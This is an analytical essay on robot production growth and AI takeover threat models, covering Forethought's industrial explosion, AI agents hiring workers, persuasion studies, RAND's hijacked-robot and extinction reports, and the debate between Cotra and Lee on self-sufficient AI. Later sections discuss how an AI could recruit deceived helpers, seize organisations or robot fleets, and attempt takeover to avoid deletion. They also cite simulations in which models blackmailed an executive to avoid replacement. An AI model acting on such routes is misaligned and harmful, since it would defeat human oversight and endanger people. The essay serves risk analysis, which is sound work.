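Unitree's total, from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), covers only two-legged machines, while AgiBot's includes robots on wheels. AgiBot's recent output looks steady. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that the company went from 10,000 robots to 15,000 in just under three months, ending in late June. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the total at 20,000 by September, so the next 5,000 took about as long.

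A doubling of the total can therefore be misleading. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that PrimeBOT, a consumer robot maker, doubled its total from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks. If it keeps making 5,000 every two weeks, the next doubling will take four weeks and the one after that eight.

Industrial robots, which are mostly factory arms, are far more numerous, but their number is growing more slowly. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, including 354,000 in China. The number in use has more than doubled in seven years. The IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. At that growth rate, annual installations would take more than nine years to double.

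### Growth by doubling

The time needed to reach a target is:

time needed = log2(target / present output) × doubling time

Here log2 gives the number of times output has to double. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two.

Ten million robots a year is a useful target because it could supply a workforce on the scale that AI systems may need. In a debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

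Humanoid robot makers have already passed 10,000 a year. Doubling IDC's half-year count gives about 50,000 for 2026, and output would have to double another 7.6 times to reach 10 million. At the latest growth rate of 432% a year, or about 2.4 doublings, that would take just over three years. IDC expects much slower growth. Its forecast of 750,000 robots in 2030 implies about one doubling a year, which would bring output to 10 million in about 2034.

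### Learning curves

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Workers find faster methods, designers remove parts, and suppliers build larger plants. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − fall per doubling)^n

Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. Nobody has a reliable figure for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest claims that one doubling halves their cost, but it doesn't publish its data. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) compares studies of other industries, in which halving the cost took about three doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy.

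| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall per doubling | Price of a $100,000 robot after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ARK Invest) | 50% | $98 |
| 3 (whole economy) | 21% | $9,900 |
| 5 | 13% | $25,000 |

The first row can't be right for long, since the materials alone would cost more than $98. But even the slowest of the three would make robots cheap enough for many more employers to buy. The early doublings are also the easiest, because doubling the number of robots ever made from 50,000 requires only 50,000 more, compared with 5 million more when the total is 5 million.

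### The industrial explosion

The forecasts above assume that people build the robots. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if robots did. Its essay, which it calls a rough research note, describes three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones and reorganises their factories. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become twice as productive and companies three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplied together, these factors would increase physical output roughly tenfold. The two productivity gains probably overlap, because well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers.

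In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the robots that work in the factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things to order. Small machines could copy themselves faster, as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

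Forethought estimates the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what their equipment is worth:

doubling time = value of equipment / value produced per year

American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of physical capital they used, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to that capital. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this time by a factor of two to four, and estimates that it would take about a year or less.

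This calculation leaves out a lot. Most factories make things like food, medicines and furniture, and couldn't easily switch to making machine tools. Mines and power stations don't count as manufacturing, but their equipment would have to double too.

The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours at twice the speed, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

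Forethought then adjusts this figure for the cost of new factories. A company normally spreads that cost over about ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have only a year to earn back its cost, so the construction cost per robot would be about ten times as high. Building a factory also takes one to two years now, and a five-month doubling would require finishing one within weeks. These constraints raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with AI might halve it again.

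Both methods therefore give a doubling time of about a year. However, when Forethought considers how its scenario would work in practice, it concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". If each doubling took three years, ten doublings would take 30 years.

Forethought expects each doubling to become faster over time. It estimates that robots would become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings, so a given workforce could then make twice as many in the same time. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three took six months each, and so on, ten doublings would take about 5.4 years instead of ten.

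Forethought uses animals with brains as a guide to the fastest possible growth. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Forethought also extends the learning curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would power 100 trillion robots, or some 12,000 for every person alive, if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Its middle estimate for the doubling time at that point is a few hours, and its most aggressive is less than a second. Such a short doubling time suggests that learning curves are no guide to growth on that scale.

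Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* assumes that energy, not materials, would set the final limit. It argues that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people mined more, used less or found substitutes. But the economy has usually grown by a few per cent a year, which gave people decades to make those changes. Forethought calls its view a guess, and accepts that a single type of equipment could hold everything else back if it was slow to improve.

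### What other industries managed

Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. A few producers have grown faster for a while.

| Product | Start | End | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft | About 6,000 in 1940 | About 96,000 in 1944 | 1 year |
| Tesla cars | About 2,650 in 2012 | 1.31 million in 2022 | 1.1 years |
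| Solar panels installed worldwide | About 1 gigawatt in 2004 | About 600 gigawatts in 2024 | 2.2 years |

A doubling time of one year has precedents, at least for a single country or company. Wartime aircraft production is the closest parallel to what might happen if a government badly wanted robots. The United States stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and switched the factories and workers to war production. A similar conversion could speed up the first few robot doublings, and Tesla is already building Optimus where it used to build cars. But a country can convert its existing factories only once, and after that it has to build new ones.

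Tesla's car production also shows how growth can end. The company delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, according to 易, a rate of just under 2 million a year. It has not doubled its output again since 2022.

### Parts, mines and factories

Humanoid robots use little material. Ten million robots weighing 60 kg each would weigh about as much as 400,000 cars, and the world makes around 90 million vehicles a year. The bottleneck is a few specialised parts. Musk says that Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier limits how fast it can be built. If Tesla could get only 2,000 sets of finger gears a week, it could finish only 2,000 robots a week, however many motors it had. Tesla's engineers are still changing the hand, and told investors in October that they had doubts about the reliability of its custom gears.

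Some of these parts come from very few places. China makes about 90% of the strong rare-earth magnets used in compact motors, and Musk said in 2025 that Chinese export controls on them had affected Optimus. The Japanese company Nabtesco has long supplied more than half of the precision gears used in the joints of larger industrial robots. Robots also need chips, which come from the same crowded industry as AI processors.

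Magnet supply could become a serious constraint as robot production grows. If each robot needs 3 kg of magnets, 10 million robots a year would use 30,000 tonnes. The world makes somewhat more than 200,000 tonnes a year, so suppliers could probably keep up. A hundred million robots a year would need 300,000 tonnes, which is more than the world now makes. New mines commonly take over ten years to get from discovery to production. Engineers can design motors with weaker magnets or none, but these motors tend to be heavier, which is a particular problem in a robot's hand.

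AI could shorten some of these delays by designing substitutes or planning construction better. Wealthy buyers could also pay suppliers to expand early. Still, if the number of robots kept doubling every year for ten years, every supplier would have to expand a thousandfold unless it already had spare capacity or sold most of its output to other industries.

### Wear

Robots that wear out have to be replaced before the number in use can grow. If output stops rising, the number in use eventually levels off at:

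robots in use = annual output × average working life

Suppose factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts two years. Once 20 million are in use, 10 million wear out every year, so every new robot replaces an old one. If each robot lasted ten years, the same factories could sustain 100 million. Musk told investors that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. If robots lasted only a month, the same factories could sustain only about 830,000.

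The problem is worse for robots that build robots, because each one has to build at least one replacement before it wears out. If a group of robots takes a year to build the same number of new robots, and each robot lasts only a year, the group never grows. Forethought's estimates don't subtract worn-out robots. Repairs would help, but they would take up robots' time, and somebody would have to make the spare parts.

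Factory arms last much longer. Factories installed 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 400,000, which implies that about 200,000 old ones were retired. The IFR has traditionally assumed a working life of 12 years, so the retirement figure partly reflects that assumption. It will probably be hard to make a humanoid with dozens of small joints last as long as a bolted-down arm.

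### Demand and the disagreement between Lee and Cotra

Robot makers also need customers. The IFR attributes the slow adoption of humanoids to high maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that institutions and companies bought most of that year's robots to help develop AI models. AgiBot has more than 300 robots at a Chinese theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores, though others inspect tablets in a factory. These buyers can support rapid growth from a low base, but they won't need 10 million robots a year. Even if demand were strong, permits could slow the construction of factories and mines.

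Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked whether, if production of such robots were already doubling each year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, he would extrapolate the trend as people do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs become very predictable once they start, but he still doubted that the robots would be durable enough to sell.

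Cotra and Lee disagree less about growth than it first appears. On Cotra's numbers, the total would pass 100 million in the 17th year and a billion in the 20th, both within Lee's range. Most of the gap between their forecasts must come from when they expect the first good enough robot. Today's shipments are little help in predicting when that robot will arrive, unless the robots of 2026 are already good enough, in which case the count of years has started.

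Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and the 2026 figures look like the beginning of such a rise. He also wanted to see progress on cost and repair, which shipment figures don't measure.

### Who would build the robots

Forethought argues that faster growth in the number of robots would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure. Faster growth would also let a country that leads in robotics gain a decisive military advantage, which gives governments a reason to hurry.

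A large robot workforce is much more likely to be built openly than in secret, because companies and governments want one. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that makes robotics central to Chinese industry. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) adds that labour shortages should keep demand growing. The hardware argument often assumes that an AI would have to build its robots in secret and that officials would notice the deliveries. If people had already bought the robots, the AI would need control of their software, but it wouldn't need to hide a factory or persuade anyone to pay for one.

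The speed of growth would determine how long people had to find and fix weaknesses in that software. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would take about five years to grow from 1 million to 30 million, and governments could track the increase through published figures. If it doubled every six weeks, as a rat population can, the same growth would take about seven months.

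## How could an AI act in the world without robots of its own?

An AI without robots could get people to work for it or take over other people's machines. If it were far more capable than today's systems, it might also design microscopic machines that copy themselves. AI agents already hire people for errands and shop work, with mixed results. Hijacked machines could do a lot of damage, but the machines in use today couldn't keep an economy running. Self-copying machines are speculative, and people disagree on how soon an AI could make them.

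### AI agents as employers

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, lets AI agents run small businesses to see how well they do. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how one agent recruited a barista by advertising the job, screening CVs, interviewing candidates by phone and making an offer. At Andon Market, a shop in the same city, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their wages, so the workers didn't have to trust an AI to pay them.

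The agents often misjudge physical surroundings they can't see. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. A camera might have shown Mona that there was no stove. But the baristas also contributed common sense, and an AI directing inexperienced workers through earpieces might get fewer such corrections.

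Neither business seems to be doing well. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café took in just over $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

Luna also needed help to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

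Managing many people at once is even harder. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to a single agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the deadline. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. An AI with millions of copies could assign one to each worker, but the copies would have to coordinate with one another.

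### Errands for $25

An AI that only needs an errand done can hire a stranger. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires a person gains the use of everything that person can do, such as driving, moving objects and meeting other people.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed two weeks later. About a third had been posted through software channels instead of the ordinary website, though a person could have been behind some of these. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median job attracted 29 applications. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel, so applicants couldn't tell whether they would be working for an AI.

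Much less work got done than these numbers suggest. Only 37 jobs were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling them. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. By December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only shows that somebody signed up. The company claims on the website of its investor Y Combinator that it is helping to run an AI-managed laundromat, among other projects.

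Some of the jobs involved fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 jobs with one false alarm. Such rules could stop crude abuse, but because they check one job description at a time, they wouldn't catch a harmful project made up of errands that each look harmless.

### Persuasion in a paid chat and in ordinary use

The AI may have to persuade people as well as pay them if it needs them to take risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI persuades people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The table compares their shifts in agreement with those of a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

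| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They lost mainly because the AI wrote so much. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in conversation, because people can't skim 300 spoken words.

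The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. But the effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after discussing a policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

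People in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a monthly payment by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

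The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with four in ten participants, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. More exposure didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Participants whose earlier chats suggested the most chances to raise the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues note that they kept the instructions restrained and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

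These results make it seem unlikely that an AI could quietly talk a whole population into accepting its rule. They are weaker evidence about whether it could recruit a few accomplices, because supporting a policy or giving away 21 pence is different from betraying an employer. An AI could approach many people, but each approach could expose it. Suppose one person in 1,000 agreed to help and one in 100 reported the request. The AI would have to approach about 1,000 people to find one accomplice, and about ten of them would report it. Both rates are invented, but open recruitment is risky for the AI whenever informers outnumber volunteers. The AI would run less of this risk if it hired people for ordinary paid work and deceived them about its purpose, since they may have nothing to report.

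An AI could also use threats to make people act for it. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, language models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The simulations show that a model can choose coercion, but not that real victims would obey for long.

### From one errand to an economy

Paying people to run 40,000 errands at $25 each would cost $1 million. At $40,000 a year each, 1,000 factory workers would cost $40 million a year, and 10 million workers would cost $400 billion a year. An AI could plausibly steal or earn enough for the errands. It could pay 10 million workers only if it already controlled a large part of the economy and could cover their wages from its output.

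Hiring strangers is therefore a poor way to get an industrial workforce. Gaining control of organisations that already have one would be much more practical. TSMC's 80,000 employees follow instructions from managers most of them have never met. If an AI controlled those managers, or had persuaded them to follow its advice, the engineers could keep doing the same jobs for the same customers. They would also have the tacit knowledge that an unskilled worker with an earpiece lacks.

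*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on a forum about AI risk, imagines an AI that secretly rules one country through human politicians. The post predicts that this would be hard to repeat everywhere at once, because an approach that works in a dictatorship may fail in a democracy. The delay between countries would also give other people and other AIs time to respond.

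An AI with such control could fill gaps in the workforce by guiding workers through cameras and earpieces, as long as it knew how to do the work. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether it would need thousands of people or tens of millions.

### RAND's warning about hijacked robots

An AI could also use machines that people have already bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) warns that a hostile state or a rogue AI might one day be able to take control of the millions of driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots already in use with a single software update.

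The worst cases involve robots that are mobile and dexterous and have enough onboard computing to run an advanced AI model. A mobile robot can reach places its owner never meant it to go, and a dexterous one can use what it finds there. Onboard computing would let a robot keep working after someone cut its connection to a data centre.

Few of today's machines have all three. A driverless car has wheels and powerful computers but no hands, and most factory arms are fixed in place. Humanoid robots come closest, but their hands are still unreliable and the most capable general-purpose models are too large to run on board. RAND's warning applies more to the robots that companies hope to sell in the next decade than to those in use now.

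Vermeer and colleagues describe threats ranging from a hijacked robot intimidating its owner to a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which could disrupt a third of American container shipping. They add that if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services.

Their main design principle is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never picks anything up doesn't need hands, and a gardening robot doesn't need to move fast. They also suggest that governments could:

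- keep general-purpose AI out of the software that controls mobile robots, and use narrower programs for navigation and specific tasks;
- allow software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations;
- block wireless signals except from authorised controllers, who could take over a malfunctioning robot through an encrypted channel;
- require a safe shutdown mode, and ban weapons on civilian robots.

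Several of these measures would conflict with how companies now build robots. Google DeepMind's 2025 system takes its plans from a large model in the cloud, and much of this year's progress came from putting general-purpose models in control. Updating by cable also wouldn't help if an AI had already corrupted the manufacturer's official software. Vermeer and colleagues accept that restrictions would have economic costs and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They still want governments to start now, because it is cheaper to change designs before the robots are widespread.

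### Why it is easier to break things than to repair them

A repair usually works only if every step does, so even a small error rate per step can ruin a long job. An attacker may need just one success among many attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If an AI tried to disable 20 machines, with an independent 10% chance of success on each, it would have an 88% chance of disabling at least one. This would be useful only if one success were enough, because the AI would almost certainly fail to disable all 20.

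Disruption also requires fewer tools than repair. A driverless car can block a road by stopping on it, but it can't replace a burnt-out transformer, which takes a crane and a crew who know how to connect the new one. A hijacked car factory couldn't do that work either, because its robot arms make a few programmed movements and depend on people to deliver parts and clear jams.

The advantage probably wouldn't last. Hijacked robots need charging and maintenance, and their owners would stop providing both once they realised what had happened. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, workers restored power within hours. An AI that caused a larger blackout might have more time, but it could also cut off its own electricity.

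### The argument from self-copying machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could do without factories. As *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* summarises his argument, the AI would design microscopic robots that manipulate matter with atomic precision and copy themselves. It could develop them in secret within weeks and would then no longer need human workers. It could also move its computation onto hardware made in the same way, so it would no longer depend on data centres that people could bomb or switch off.

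Living cells are the best evidence that this might be possible, because they copy themselves from common materials without a fab or a mine. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram could also copy itself, it would need about 60 doublings to become a tonne of machines. That would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day, if the machines never ran short of energy or materials, though in practice they would.

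Chemists have doubted the idea for decades. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that a mechanical hand made of atoms would be too bulky and too sticky to place other atoms one by one. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised molecular manufacturing, replied that cells build complicated molecules without such hands. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and so can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, which would settle the dispute.

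Smalley's last point matters for the hardware argument because an AI might design something that multiplies like a cell and still have nothing new to run on. The forum post also assumes that an AI's computations can't move into biological material. In that case, the AI would still need its chips and power stations after the tiny machines had spread.

Slow experiments are another obstacle. If each round of laboratory work took a week and the design needed 50 rounds, the project would take almost a year, however fast the AI could think. Supporters of Yudkowsky's view expect a much more intelligent AI to need far fewer rounds. If it needed five, the project would take five weeks. They can point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out through slow experiments. But predicting the shape of one molecule is much easier than designing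 thousands of parts that work together and copy one another, so AlphaFold's success supports only some of the expected speed-up.

People also run the laboratories and could refuse suspicious work, and the forum post suggests that governments could monitor or close the relevant ones. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that laboratory staff often don't know what their work is ultimately for. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to make small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves.

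Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly a very intelligent AI could discover radically new technology. Lee thinks enough smart AIs would probably succeed, but that it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra finds it hard to argue that a faster route is very unlikely.

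Superintelligence and molecular manufacturing aren't independent possibilities, though many sceptics consider both unlikely and the combination even less likely. If each had a 10% chance and neither affected the other, the chance of both would be 1%. If superintelligence raised the chance of molecular manufacturing to 50%, the chance of both would be 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a person's view of this argument depends largely on their view of superintelligence.

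The forum post also describes a scenario without molecular machines, in which the AI secretly controls a country and has robots build more robots there. Its author guesses that this might take about a year and names chip fabs as the main difficulty. A year looks far too short, given how long TSMC needed for its first Arizona fab.

### Which stages of a takeover each could serve

| Substitute | First hostile move | Keeping control | Surviving without people |
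|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes, with a few helpers who are willing or deceived | Yes, if the AI controls the organisations that employ them | No |
| Hijacked machines | Yes, mainly through disruption | Only with people to maintain them | Not with today's machines |
| Self-copying machines | Possibly, if they can exist | Possibly | Only if they can also make or replace computers and power supplies |

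Without robots of its own, an AI could keep today's industry running only by relying on people, which would give it a strong reason to keep many of them alive. Hijacked machines might become more useful for the later stages if robots learn to repair one another.

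## Would dependence on people prevent a takeover or only delay it?

Dependence on people gives a competent AI a strong reason not to kill everyone before it can look after itself. It does much less to stop an AI from taking control and keeping people at work. This protection would end once machines could do the work, which Cotra expects within about ten years and Lee in about fifty. Either delay could still prevent a takeover if people used the time to find and correct dangerous systems.

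### Killing everyone too early

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because nobody would be left to run its power stations and chip factories. AI Impacts answers four objections to this argument.

An AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain, but its future would then depend on untested skills. It could test them beforehand, though AI Impacts expects people to notice. People might even ask for such a test, for example by telling an AI to design self-replicating space probes, which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request.

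An AI could also enslave skilled people, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts accepts this in principle, but points out that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they live in many countries with different politics. The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived, but such an AI would have less reason to seize power.

The reply about untested skills is convincing for an AI that is not under threat. But an AI that expected its developer to delete it next week might attempt a takeover even with only a small chance of running the grid alone, because waiting would leave it with no chance at all.

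One reader complained that AI Impacts had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had overlooked partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the post didn't help estimate how many more. One partial solution is for the AI to learn the most urgent skills first. Arcade Rhetoric's *Extinction Attacks* estimates that an AI would have to take over power generation within hours or days, but could leave some other work for months or years. Most chips would outlast the grid by years, so an AI with its own solar farm and a stock of spares might use that time to learn how to run a fab. This would still be risky, but less so than AI Impacts suggests.

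An AI also has to recognise that it depends on people. The same post appears on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). One reader there argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would have foreseen the problem and made itself independent first. Another imagines a much less capable successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that a user instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. It acts out the role of a villain without thinking ahead and wrecks the networks that people rely on. When it later calls for maintenance, it gets no response. AI Impacts' argument concerns what a competent AI would choose, so it offers little reassurance about an incompetent one.

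### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Killing almost everyone didn't count, because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000.

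The table combines his account with passages from the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Method | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't reach everyone, and some people would survive the nuclear winter | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them | Can't rule out extinction, or say how likely it is |
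| Powerful greenhouse gases | The AI would have to hide the production of several hundred million tonnes | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

RAND also warns that a combination of methods might succeed where each would fail alone.

According to RAND, an AI would need a motive, control of key systems, the ability to deceive people and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The Sociable reports that in the pandemic scenario, RAND expects the infrastructure AI now runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that still depended on it would then stop working while isolated communities were still alive.

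RAND's maintenance requirement is easier to meet than the one in AI Impacts' argument. An AI that only wanted to finish killing people might need to run for just a few years, and spare racks with their own power supply could last that long. If it also wanted to keep running long afterwards, it would have to make new chips.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND from the Dutch group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a very intelligent AI might not limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. Its main criticism is that RAND got the order of events wrong. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead use enough force to make resistance seem pointless. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in this way could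 kill people later by any method it chose.

A commenter defended RAND's decision to limit its study to extinction, and asked the critics for a concrete strategy that the study had missed. The Rotterdam example also understates what conquest requires. The deaths there were about 0.01% of the Dutch population, but a German army was already in the country and stayed for five years. An AI would need a substitute for that army, such as a government whose police and soldiers obeyed it.

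### Turchin's case for robots without nanotechnology

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could kill everyone, and itself, without robots. The AI could also rule the world without robots by making people work for it. But to rule a world without people, it would need machines that could run an industrial economy alone.

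Turchin's scenario requires neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology, because many people doubt that nanotechnology is possible. In it, an AI secretly rules a country and builds robots there, including humanoids that operate machines designed for people. The AI then attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

Turchin acknowledges a serious weakness in his scenario. The robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and other countries could attack it at any point before then. The AI might build underground to avoid detection, but it would then have no sunlight for power. Without nanotechnology, the AI therefore loses most of its speed and secrecy. The scenario is more plausible if a government openly builds the robots for its own reasons and the AI takes control of them later.

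### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that could outlive us, because people kept arguing about what counted as human-level AI. In Planned Obsolescence she stresses that ability alone isn't enough. AI systems might be able to run every power station while people still did the work. If those people were gone, the systems might be unable to put enough robots in place before the grid failed, in which case they would not be self-sufficient, however intelligent they were.

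She expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and it would be unclear whether those people could be replaced.

Later in 2026, Cotra described three thresholds in the process, each based on what would happen to a sector's output if people suddenly stopped working in it. The example for parity uses invented figures.

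| Threshold | If people stopped working | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet reached | Output stops | Farming today |
| Adequacy | Some output continues | Farm machines bring in a small harvest alone |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would without AI | A research company slows by 60% without its staff and by 80% without its AI |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Chess, where a human partner only holds the computer back |

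The share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines don't have to add up to 100%, because production depends on both together. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, even though the machines can't farm without people.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chipmaking equipment to power stations. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. As companies then installed AI and built enough robots, AI production would pass the same thresholds. By the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military, and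 Cotra thinks AI systems could take over easily if they wanted to.

An AI could survive without people long before then. Suppose the world adds 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, and 9% of working chips fail each year. If everyone died and output fell by 99%, the AI would still get 330,000 a year. The number of working chips would eventually level off at:

330,000 / 0.09 = about 3.7 million H100-equivalents

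That could run more than 6 million copies of a large model working from long texts. The population would last but wouldn't grow, so it wouldn't meet Cotra's full definition of self-sufficiency. Getting from no output to 1% is the difficult step, because a chip industry missing one essential material or machine usually makes no chips.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and considers it more likely than not within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep operating and growing for centuries. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is fifty years, and he isn't sure it will ever exist.

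Most of this gap comes from the assumptions that Cotra and Lee make about physical work.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| What holds robots back? | Mainly software | Hands, durability and the cost of repairs |
| Who does the last few per cent of a job? | General-purpose robots | People, working beside specialised machines |
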